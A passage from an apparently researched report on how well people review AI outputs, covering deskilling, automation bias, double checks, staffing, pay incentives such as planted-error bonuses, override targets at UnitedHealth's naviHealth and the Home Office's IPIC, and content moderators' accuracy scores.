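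All the doctors in the Polish study had learned to do colonoscopies without AI. Future reviewers may not have had that chance, and there is little evidence on how well they will do. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines trials in which trainees found more adenomas with AI, but none of those trials tested them later without it.

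### Practice without the AI

Aviation and nuclear power had to keep operators' skills current long before workplaces began reviewing AI outputs. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience was. US rules require airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in an aircraft type in the past 90 days before they fly it in service. Reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter and pass an operating test every year. Those who fall short on shifts must work 40 hours under supervision before they resume.

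An organisation might let staff practice lapse even if it weighs the trade-offs sensibly, because human skill prevents fewer errors day to day when an automated checker is good. Gan and Gan simulated this choice. The organisation with the best checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked and 21.5% just after it failed. The corresponding figures for the organisation with the weakest checker were 86.8% and 75.0%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they show why good results with the AI running are poor evidence that staff could manage without it.

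Retraining reviewers after a problem appears may also take too long. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill each month and new training first helps in the fifth month. To still be good enough in the fourth month, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the required skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling yet. Regular practice without AI is a reasonable precaution, but nobody has shown how much practice a reviewer of AI outputs needs.

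### Training on the AI's failures

Reviewers with the right skills can still trust an AI too much if they have only ever seen it work. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports a 2008 experiment on whether experiencing an aid's failures reduces this excess trust. In the experiment, 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. One student was excluded for not following the instructions.

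The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, half of them also saw it miss two of ten faults. In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen it miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in training, but in a workplace that first failure could harm someone.

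The training did not protect students from wrong advice. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of students followed it, with similar proportions in both groups. Students who had seen missed alarms looked at the system's readings more often when the aid was silent, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, participants who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely between alarms. People seem to learn which function of an aid is unreliable, so the training has to include every kind of failure that matters. For an AI that summarises a case file and recommends a decision, that means including summaries that omit a page of the file as well as bad recommendations.

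More checking doesn't always lead people to reject wrong advice. A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey suggest in *Misuse of automation* that people sometimes discount contradictory information or look at it without taking it in. Besides instructions on which information to check, reviewers may therefore need practice in rejecting the AI's advice, with feedback on whether they were right.

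General awareness training has worked less well. The warning alone left most of the students unprepared for the first missed alarm, and training in how AI works did not stop wrong advice from misleading the physicians in the trial that Sánchez reviewed. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts. Bahner and colleagues' result is compatible with that conclusion, since practice with missed alarms reduced omission errors but did not eliminate them. But their experiment was small and tested students on the same day as the training. Dissanayake and colleagues' reviewers may have relaxed after a single correct output, so the benefit of practice could fade unless reviewers encounter failures regularly.

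### What a second checker adds

An organisation can add a second reviewer to catch errors the first one misses. The gain depends on how many of those errors the second reviewer catches. Suppose each catches 60% of errors alone. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval, trusts it and catches only 20% of the remaining errors, together they catch 68%.

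Even two reviewers who work separately may miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose each reviewer catches 95% of easy errors and 25% of hard ones, and half of the errors are hard. Each reviewer catches 60% overall, but together they catch only about 72%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind does little to catch the hard errors, which require better evidence or a different kind of expertise.

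Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, observed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. The nurses checked independently for 36 of the 3,563 (1%). For 92.5%, one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as the dose they expected the other to find.

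Where policy required double checks, errors were about as common in doses that received one as in doses that didn't, but the comparison is imprecise because only 231 doses lacked a complete double check. Where checks were optional, errors were less common in the doses that nurses chose to double-check, but those nurses may also have been more careful in other ways. The study doesn't show what share of errors the checks caught, because it counted errors in the doses that patients received, and that number depends on both how many errors nurses made and how many a colleague caught.

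Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) measured error detection directly in a small simulation trial, *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*. They planted two errors and randomly assigned nurses to check alone or in pairs. Nurses caught a wrong vial 54% of the time alone and 100% of the time in pairs. They caught a wrong dose for the patient's weight 9% of the time alone and 33% of the time in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. A second checker probably helps, but pairs in this trial still missed the dosing error most of the time.

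### When staff are short

In Westbrook and colleagues' study, double checks took nurses an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. A short-staffed ward has to take that time from other work or do the checks faster. In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety* (Galt, Fuji and colleagues, 2019), pharmacists in Nebraska attributed most errors and near misses to workload and said that they happen even with double checks. The survey dates from 2008, and only about a quarter of the state's pharmacists replied.

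Studies of pharmacists show why a deployer shouldn't use the number of errors people make to estimate how many they catch. *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services* (Shao, Chan and colleagues, 2020) used records from two large medical centres in Taiwan, where pharmacists both dispense drugs and check doctors' prescriptions, suggesting changes where they see a problem. The table shows how each rate differed with one more prescription per pharmacist per day.

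| | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested changes to prescriptions (catching) | 3% fewer | 2% fewer |
| Reported dispensing errors (making) | 3% fewer | 1% more |

Busier pharmacists consistently suggested fewer changes to prescriptions. In the earlier period they also reported fewer dispensing errors of their own, so a hospital that tracked only those errors would have seen no sign of trouble. The number of suggestions is only a rough measure of how many errors pharmacists caught, because Shao and colleagues did not know how many prescriptions were wrong, and busy pharmacists may also record less.

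Malone, Abarca and colleagues (2007) studied US pharmacies in *Pharmacist Workload and Pharmacy Characteristics Associated With the Dispensing of Potentially Clinically Important Drug-Drug Interactions*. The risk that a pharmacy would dispense a pair of drugs that can interact dangerously rose by about 3% for each additional prescription per pharmacist-hour. Doctors may have chosen some of these pairs deliberately.

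For nurses, the closest equivalent is noticing that a patient is getting worse. In *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction*, Aiken, Clarke and colleagues (2002) studied surgical patients in Pennsylvania. The odds that a patient with complications would die were 7% higher for each additional patient per nurse. Survival also depends on treatment, and better-staffed hospitals may differ in other ways. None of these three studies tested double checks, so it is uncertain how well double checks work during a shortage. But if a manager adds a second checker without adding hours, both checks will probably be weaker.

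### What a deployer can find out before launch

The most direct indicator is how well the intended reviewers do the task without the AI, on cases with known answers. The test should include the kinds of cases the AI gets wrong, because those may be harder for people too. To catch 90% of errors while wrongly rejecting 5% of correct outputs, for example, reviewers need a sensitivity (d′) of 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. If they score well below this without the AI, the plan relies on the AI to help them find its own errors. A good score is less conclusive, since reviewers may defer to the AI once they see its answer.

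Reviewers' average years in the job are easy to look up, but it is more useful to know how many of them have done the task without AI, and how recently. Even the most experienced mammogram readers gave the correct rating less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in more of their patients than their senior colleagues did, though the two groups' patients differed.

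If departures are spread evenly and the organisation replaces people at once, the share of reviewers still learning at any time is roughly the annual turnover rate multiplied by the training time in years. A team of 25 with 40% turnover and six months' training will have about five learners. If experienced reviewers catch 80% of errors and learners catch 50%, the team catches 74%. Turnover also removes people who know how to do the work without AI. At 40% turnover, if everyone is equally likely to leave, only about 22% of the original team will remain after three years.

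To assess training, the deployer should count the hours reviewers have spent judging real or realistic failures of this AI and learning whether they were right. A presentation on automation bias doesn't count. This training becomes less useful when the supplier releases a new version that fails in different ways.

Reviewers need time reserved on the rota to practise without AI, and someone has to record whether they do. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to schedule more manual flying. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the regulator was not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew manually.

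Finally, the deployer can compare the rota with the hours at which outputs arrive. Suppose that a third of the hospitals' 60 wrong scans a day arrive at night, when a general emergency doctor covers for the radiologists. If the catch rate is 80% by day and 30% at night, 22 errors get through each day, 14 of them at night. The deployer can also compare staffing with workload at peak times and for each role in the review. Gan and Gan describe a large AI research conference where submissions rose by 60% between 2024 and 2025 and the number of reviewers more than doubled. The number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make the decisions, grew by only 32%, so each handled 14.1 submissions instead of 11.6. A company that hires more first-line reviewers can create the same bottleneck if the specialists who settle doubtful cases work only on weekdays.

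## Pay, performance targets and authority to overrule the AI

Skilled reviewers with enough time may still approve outputs without reading them if they gain nothing by reading. Checking takes effort every time, and it rarely changes the result when the AI is usually right.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out when a fully informed, rational person will accept an AI's answer instead of solving the problem alone. Let P_AI be the probability that the AI is right and P_H the probability that the person would be right unaided. Let S be how much better off the person is after a correct result than after a wrong one, and λ the cost of the effort. The person accepts the AI's answer if

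P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/S.

Suppose a reviewer who works through a case is right 95% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and a correct result is worth $5 more to the reviewer than a wrong one. Working through the case is then worth an average of 25 cents to the reviewer (5% of $5). If the reviewer wouldn't do that work for less than 40 cents, they will accept the AI's answer. A wrong result might cost the organisation thousands of dollars, but that doesn't affect the reviewer's choice unless they share the loss or care about it.

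Small changes can have large effects on a reviewer like this. In the example, the threshold is 87%, so the reviewer works through every case if the AI is right 86% of the time and none if it is right 88%. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds similar abrupt shifts in a broader model of workers who choose how much to delegate and how much to verify.

People seem to save effort when an AI looks reliable. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants tried less hard when the AI was confident. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so making less effort isn't the same as trusting the AI too much.

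### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argue that paying reviewers for correct results gets more expensive as the AI gets better, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, a rational company might respond by delaying the AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

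Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model the AI is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 that the employer can't observe. The effort costs the reviewer c(e) and produces a catch rate of q(e). If the employer pays R for each correct output, the reviewer expects to gain

R × [1 − p × (1 − q(e))] − c(e).

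A little more effort raises the expected reward at the rate R × p × q′(e) and the cost at the rate c′(e), and the reviewer stops adding effort where the two are equal. In the simplest case, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, which gives R × p = e, or

R = e / p.

To get an effort of 0.5, at which the reviewer catches half the errors, the employer has to pay 10 per correct output if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and 100 if it is wrong 0.5% of the time. If full effort on one item costs the reviewer the equivalent of 50 cents, these payments are $10 and $100, for an effort that costs the reviewer 12.5 cents.

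| Payment scheme | Reward | Average pay per item at e = 0.5 | Average pay for approving everything unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per correct output, p = 5% | $10 | $9.75 | $9.50 |
| Per correct output, p = 0.5% | $100 | $99.75 | $99.50 |
| Per planted error caught, 5% of items planted, any p | $10 | $0.25 | $0 |

Nearly all the money in the first two rows pays for the AI's accuracy, and the reviewer would receive it without reading anything.

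Yin and colleagues prove that if pay is linear in observed accuracy and the reviewer is risk-neutral (cares only about the average payment), the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Ordinary spot checks don't avoid this, because the AI also got most of the checked items right.

Better-designed pay schemes can reduce the problem. Suppose the employer pays a prize only if a whole batch of 100 outputs is correct, and the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time. A reviewer who reads nothing wins the prize 61% of the time, and one who catches half the errors wins it 78% of the time, so effort affects the reviewer's pay much more than it would under payment per item. But Yin and colleagues show that under any scheme based only on accuracy, the required payment grows without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. For a risk-neutral reviewer, it grows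 at least as fast as log(1/p). That lower bound rises about 1.8-fold when p falls from 5% to 0.5%, compared with tenfold for linear pay, so the paradox could be fairly mild for an employer with a well-designed scheme.

Most employers would probably not raise the reward at all as the AI improved. If the reward in the simple case stays at $10, the reviewer's effort falls in step with p:

| AI error rate | Share of errors caught | Wrong outputs after review |
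|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% |

When the AI's error rate improves from 8% to 5%, more errors get through, so a company might rationally prefer the worse AI. At 0.5%, the reviewer does almost nothing, but fewer errors get through than in any other row. The most errors get through in the middle of the range, where the AI is good enough to discourage checking but still makes many mistakes.

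### Paying for caught errors

Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors among the real outputs and pay the reviewer a bonus for each planted error they correct. Employers can also use planted errors to measure the catch rate. In the simple case, if a share ρ of items are planted and the bonus is b, the reviewer chooses effort e = ρ × b. A $10 bonus on 5% of items therefore gives an effort of 0.5 whatever the AI's own error rate, at an average cost of 25 cents per item plus the cost of preparing the planted errors. Each planted item has to show the reviewer a wrong AI answer, because paying bonuses on test items that the AI gets right would reward the reviewer for agreeing with it.

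An employer could instead pay for each real error caught. Yin and colleagues' theorems don't cover this, because the payment depends on whether the AI was wrong as well as on whether the final output is right. In the simple case, the employer would have to pay $10 per catch at p = 5% and $100 at p = 0.5%, but would pay less often at the lower error rate, so the average cost would stay at 25 cents per item. However, paying $100 per catch would strongly tempt reviewers to report errors that aren't there. Someone would have to verify every claim, and the false rejection rate could still rise.

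### What the model leaves out

This model assumes that the reviewer knows p, knows exactly how effort affects the catch rate, and cares only about money and effort. It also assumes that full effort catches every error, that the reviewer never spoils a correct output, and that the reviewer can't recognise planted errors without checking them. A real reviewer who believes the AI is wrong 5% of the time when the true figure is 0.5% will work harder than the model predicts, at least until a long run of correct outputs changes their mind.

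Professional duty is the more important omission. According to Knowledge at Wharton's article, professional norms alone are not enough to sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. That probably depends on what the norm is about. A radiologist with no financial incentive might feel as bad about missing a bleed as about losing $10. In the simple case, this radiologist's effort is p × 10, which is 0.5 when the tool is wrong 5% of the time and 0.05 when it is wrong 0.5% of the time. Concern about consequences therefore motivates less effort as errors become rarer, just as a financial reward does. But a radiologist who thinks that reading every scan properly is part of the job has a reason to do so that doesn't depend on p. If so, a hospital that wants to rely on duty should focus more on its habits and standards for reading scans than on reminding staff how terrible a missed bleed would be.

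Legal liability is another way to make errors costly. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) concludes from a theoretical model that holding an AI system's operators liable for the harm it causes can be desirable only if liability leads them to monitor the system.

Employers may also decide that careful work isn't worth paying for. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a firm that can pay only for results, where careless work sometimes succeeds by luck. To make careful work worthwhile for the worker, the pay for a good result must be at least the dollar value of the extra effort divided by the chance that careless work fails. If the worker values the extra effort at $1 and careless work fails 10% of the time, the pay must be at least $10. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only a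 little easier, which widens the gap in effort. If the extra effort is then valued at $2, the pay must rise to $20. In the model, some firms then switch to low-paid jobs that require little effort, even where careful work would have created more value in total. A firm that did this with a review step would keep its reviewers but stop paying enough to make careful review worthwhile for them.

Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a related free-riding effect. Better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay more to prevent shirking. Three groups of economists have reached similar conclusions, but they started from similar assumptions, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about how reviewers behave.

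### Experiments with bonuses and scrutiny

Holstein and colleagues tested incentives on 180 people recruited online. Each had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs, and saw an AI's answer and its confidence for each one. They could accept the AI's answer or classify the photograph themselves on a separate screen with 16 options. The researchers picked the photographs so that the AI did better on a third, people did better on another third, and the two did about equally well on the rest.

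One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves. The last group also earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus only where AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
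| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced the share of AI answers that people accepted outright. But with a bonus on every photograph, many people clicked "solve" and then entered the AI's answer anyway. Some must have reached that answer themselves, since people working alone will often agree with a correct AI, but several participants said they had copied it for the money. A manager who looked only at how often reviewers chose to work independently would have judged this scheme the most successful of the three.

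The targeted bonus seems to have done better, with its largest gain on the photographs where people had most to add. This fits the advice in Knowledge at Wharton's article that oversight is cheaper when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. The evidence is weak, though. The overall gain was about a tenth of a standard deviation, which was significant in the researchers' weighted test but would not be distinguishable from chance in a conventional comparison of two groups of 60. People with the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load and completed fewer photographs. Multiplying the averages suggests they got about 15 right in five minutes, compared with 16 for the group without a bonus. The scheme also needs an AI whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and it would not help with errors the AI makes with high confidence.

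Scrutiny alone may not be enough either, since filming searchers in the laboratory did not remove the prevalence effect. None of these participants could lose a job or a licence over a mistake, so accountability at work might have a stronger effect. It could also make reviewers defensive. They have a reason to reject too much if their employer punishes missed errors but not false rejections, and a reason to approve if it investigates only overrides.

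### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Many systems let a reviewer accept an output with one click but require a written explanation to reject it. Suppose a reviewer thinks stopping a wrong output is worth 20 minutes of work, and rejecting takes six minutes longer than accepting. Rejecting is worthwhile only if the reviewer thinks the chance of an error is at least 6/20, or 30%, so an output with a perceived 20% chance of error is accepted. A daily target discourages rejection further. A reviewer who must finish 80 cases in 5.5 hours has about four minutes for each, so the extra six minutes for a rejection take up the time for about one and a half other cases.

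The UK's Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, training materials mention recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the settlement scheme for EU citizens. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have less time to undo a mistaken acceptance than a mistaken rejection. Privacy International argues that targets and backlogs add to the temptation to accept.

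The Home Office says that IPIC does not make automated decisions and that a member of staff considers each recommendation. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, quotes the Home Office as saying that "There are no targets on levels of accept and rejects." That would rule out direct pressure to agree with the software, but targets for the number of cases an official completes could still encourage acceptance if rejections take longer. In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and another tool. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) alleges that "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The documents show that rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting one, but not how many wrong recommendations officials accept because of this.

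Asking reviewers to explain why they rejected an output helps developers find faults and may prevent careless rejections. An organisation can keep these benefits while evening out the effort of accepting and rejecting, for example by offering a short list of reasons for rejection and asking reviewers to justify a random sample of acceptances. Extra work doesn't always stop people from overriding a system, as the call screeners in Allegheny County showed.

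### A target for matching the algorithm

A manager can also discourage overrides by setting a target for how closely decisions follow the AI. The news outlet STAT reported that this happened at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US health insurer UnitedHealth. NaviHealth's staff handle nursing home stays after hospital for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance programme for older people. The company uses an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient will need this care.

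According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the length an algorithm projected, then tightened it to 1%. When employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, which summarizes STAT's series, adds that employees risked being fired if they did not keep to the predictions.

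A 1% margin leaves almost no room for judgement. If a case manager has 50 patients with an average predicted stay of 20 days, the predictions add up to 1,000 days. Assuming the target applies to that total, it allows ten extra days, enough for one patient who needs 30 days instead of 20. After that, the case manager can give a patient more time only by sending someone else home early. The old 3% target would have allowed 30 extra days.

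UnitedHealth and naviHealth told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. A spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, said the tool is not used to make coverage determinations, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in November 2023. The judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over records of performance evaluations, pay and discipline, going back to November 2017, for the care coordinators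 and medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care. These records could show whether the company rewarded staff for following the algorithm. The order does not settle whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage, which the company calls a "faulty premise".

The same order cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Pressure to follow the algorithm could explain the increase, but so could a stricter coverage policy.

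The case was still pending at the end of September 2026 (Potter, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, 2026). The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat it as a class action, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives an expected trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. In August the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. The plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) says that customers overpaid for their insurance because the company replaced the promised review with an algorithm. No court has yet ruled on whether the staff had real freedom to disagree with the algorithm.

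### Authority to stop the process

In STAT's account, case managers could object to a prediction, but physician reviewers had the final say. When one person spots errors and another decides, the catch rate depends on both. If case managers object to 80% of the wrong predictions and physicians uphold a quarter of those objections, review corrects only 20% of the errors. Training case managers to spot every error would raise that only to 25% if physicians still upheld a quarter of the objections.

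Authority to reject one output also differs from authority to stop the AI. Suppose a faulty update to the hospitals' head-scan tool raises its error rate from 3% to 30%. Of 2,000 outputs a day, 600 are wrong, and radiologists who still catch 80% of them miss 120 a day instead of 12. If only a committee that meets once a week can suspend the tool, as many as 840 errors could pass before it acts. If the radiologist on duty can suspend it within an hour of the fault appearing, about five pass. The delay also includes the time it takes someone to notice the fault, and the physicians in the heart-sound trial were slow to realise that their AI had deteriorated. Whoever can stop the tool therefore needs current figures on its errors from all the reviewers, since one person may see only a few.

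Knowledge at Wharton's article recommends building jobs around deciding when to trust the AI rather than constantly monitoring it. That works only if the decision changes what happens. Suspending the tool means staff have to do the work without it, and a manager with a throughput target will be reluctant to allow that unless the organisation has planned for the slower pace.

### Indicators in pay, procedures and past cases

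A deployer can begin with what the organisation measures and rewards. The bonus rules, the dashboards and the criteria for the last round of performance reviews are more informative than job descriptions, which usually mention careful judgement. Speed targets reward approval wherever approval is quicker. Accuracy scores, which many content moderators work under, reward agreement with the AI when it is nearly always right. A limit on overrides is the clearest warning sign, because it caps the catch rate. If the AI is wrong on a share p of outputs and reviewers may override at most a share k, they can catch no more than k/p of the errors, even if every override corrects a real error. With a limit of 1% and an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the catch rate cannot exceed 20%. An informal expectation that overrides will be rare has the same effect, so a deployer can also ask reviewers what override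 rate their manager would question.

The extra time a rejection takes is easy to measure. Someone can process the same output twice, once to accept it and once to reject it, and time everything that follows, including forms, calls, approvals and any later meeting to defend the decision. How much the difference matters depends mainly on the time the rota allows per item. If a rejection takes as long as five acceptances, a reviewer who is behind schedule has a strong reason to let a doubtful output pass. The deployer should also check whether the reviewer's productivity score counts a rejected item as completed work immediately or only after someone has fixed it.

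The deployer should ask who can stop the process on each shift, and then ask that person how they would do it. If they would have to look up the procedure, or first call a manager who is unavailable at that hour, their authority is mostly nominal. A drill provides better evidence. The deployer can have the person suspend the AI at a quiet time, record how long outputs keep reaching customers or patients, and see whether the remaining staff can keep up.

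Staff will know what happened to people who used their authority, and this probably influences them more than the written policy does, though it is harder for a deployer to find out. The deployer can take the last few occasions when someone stopped the AI or overruled it in a costly case, and check whether the decision stood, how long the person spent defending it, and how it was described in their next performance review. Cases where the person turned out to be wrong are especially useful, because reviewers who stop an AI on reasonable suspicion will sometimes be mistaken, and if they suffered for it, their colleagues will wait until they are certain. If nobody has stopped the AI or overruled it in a costly case, the organisation can't assume that nobody needed to. It can look up the AI's known failures and ask the people on duty at the time whether they noticed anything and, if so, why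 they let it go.

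## Content moderation as large-scale human review

Social media platforms run some of the largest human review operations in the world. Their moderators simultaneously face several of the pressures described so far, including high volume, speed targets and accuracy scores. More public data is available on moderation than on most review work, because the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish figures on errors, staff and appeals.

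### From a flag to an appeal

An item usually reaches a moderator because a user reported it or because it was flagged by a classifier, which is software that estimates whether an item breaks the rules. Facebook's software then ranks the queue by how serious the suspected violation is, how fast the item is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The moderator compares the item with a written policy and leaves it up, makes it less visible or removes it. An auditor later checks a sample of these decisions, and users can appeal a decision, which leads to a second review.

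Software makes many decisions without a moderator. In the first half of 2025, it made 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the EU. The share was 99% for spam, 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and harassment, and 11% for violence and incitement. People therefore decide most removals where the meaning depends on who is speaking to whom. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, notes that the cases left for human moderators are often the most complex and distressing.

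When a classifier flags a post, the flag is the AI output under review. The catch rate is the share of wrong flags that the moderator dismisses, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct flags that the moderator dismisses. If neither the classifier nor a user flags a violation, no moderator sees it.

### Fifteen to twenty seconds per item

Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 commercial content moderators in India for *To let content be or not be* (2025). The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that these moderators routinely had around 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds for each. Moderators also have to be at least 95% accurate, according to *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), a shorter account of the study by the same researchers.

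One moderator, who checked audio for an Indian platform, said she would never recommend making content less visible because it took too long. Researchers watched her work over a shared screen. Reducing visibility took four steps, while removing a post or ending a live stream took two. She skipped items that needed the longer procedure, so impersonations, for example, often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. On some platforms, the extra steps instead led moderators to remove posts that they should only have made less visible.

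Another moderator used software that highlighted suspect words in yellow. Her supervisor had told her to leave none of them on a profile, and the researchers saw her delete them without considering the context. A reviewer who follows that instruction catches none of the software's wrong flags, however good her judgement is. She may also have lacked the context she needed, because the tools that queue items for review often separate them from the surrounding conversation.

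Moderators also told the researchers that they reduce long guidelines to a short list of clear violations they can remember. Job insecurity adds to the pressure to work this way. One freelancer's work group received a message that people who couldn't complete the targets "may leave". Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that moderators aim for plausible decisions more than consistent ones.

Other sources describe a similar pace. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, based on 38 interviews in India with moderators, contractors, trade unions and others, also reports that moderators have targets for quality and quantity and make decisions within a few seconds. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2024) cites reports of daily quotas from 100 to 1,000 items and of one platform that allows 15 seconds per video. The short times are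 well documented, but none of this research compares error rates at different speeds. The shortcuts that the researchers saw on screen are better evidence than general complaints about pressure, though they come from very few people.

### What an accuracy score measures

Platforms usually score moderators by having someone check a sample of their decisions. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Metrics for Content Moderation* defines the error rate as the share of decisions that this check finds wrong. Errors can include wrongful removals, missed violations, decisions that cite the wrong rule, and technical errors. The guide says it may be worth accepting more wrongful removals where a missed violation could lead to serious physical harm. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish wrongful removals from missed violations.

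A moderator with a 95% accuracy target can make 75 mistakes in a shift of 1,500 items and still meet it. Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the moderator catches the software's mistakes. If 95% of the software's flags are correct, a moderator who confirms every flag without reading the item will be 95% accurate but catch none of the wrong flags.

Small samples also make the score unreliable. Suppose an auditor checks 50 decisions a week from a moderator who is right exactly 95% of the time. In about 46% of weeks, the sample will contain three or more mistakes and the moderator will miss the target. If moderators could lose their jobs for missing it, they have a reason to avoid difficult items whenever the system lets them.

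A larger sample would reduce the noise, but the score would still measure agreement with the auditor, who can also be wrong. Suppose that a moderator is right in a share m of yes-or-no decisions and an auditor in a share a. If their mistakes are independent, they agree in a share

m × a + (1 − m) × (1 − a)

of cases. With both right 90% of the time, that is 82%. If they instead make their mistakes on exactly the same items, they agree 100% of the time, although 10% of the decisions are wrong.

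Moderators and auditors are likely to make the same mistakes because they learn the same rules. If the policy lists a word as a slur but one community uses it as a friendly greeting, the moderator and the auditor may both wrongly treat the greeting as a violation. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that the people who decide appeals also share the platform's policy, training and tools. A shared misreading of the policy therefore makes audit results look better and reduces the number of successful appeals.

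Even a competent audit may not improve decisions. Agarwal and colleagues cite a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5 to 10% of draft opinions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often the appeal court later sent cases back.

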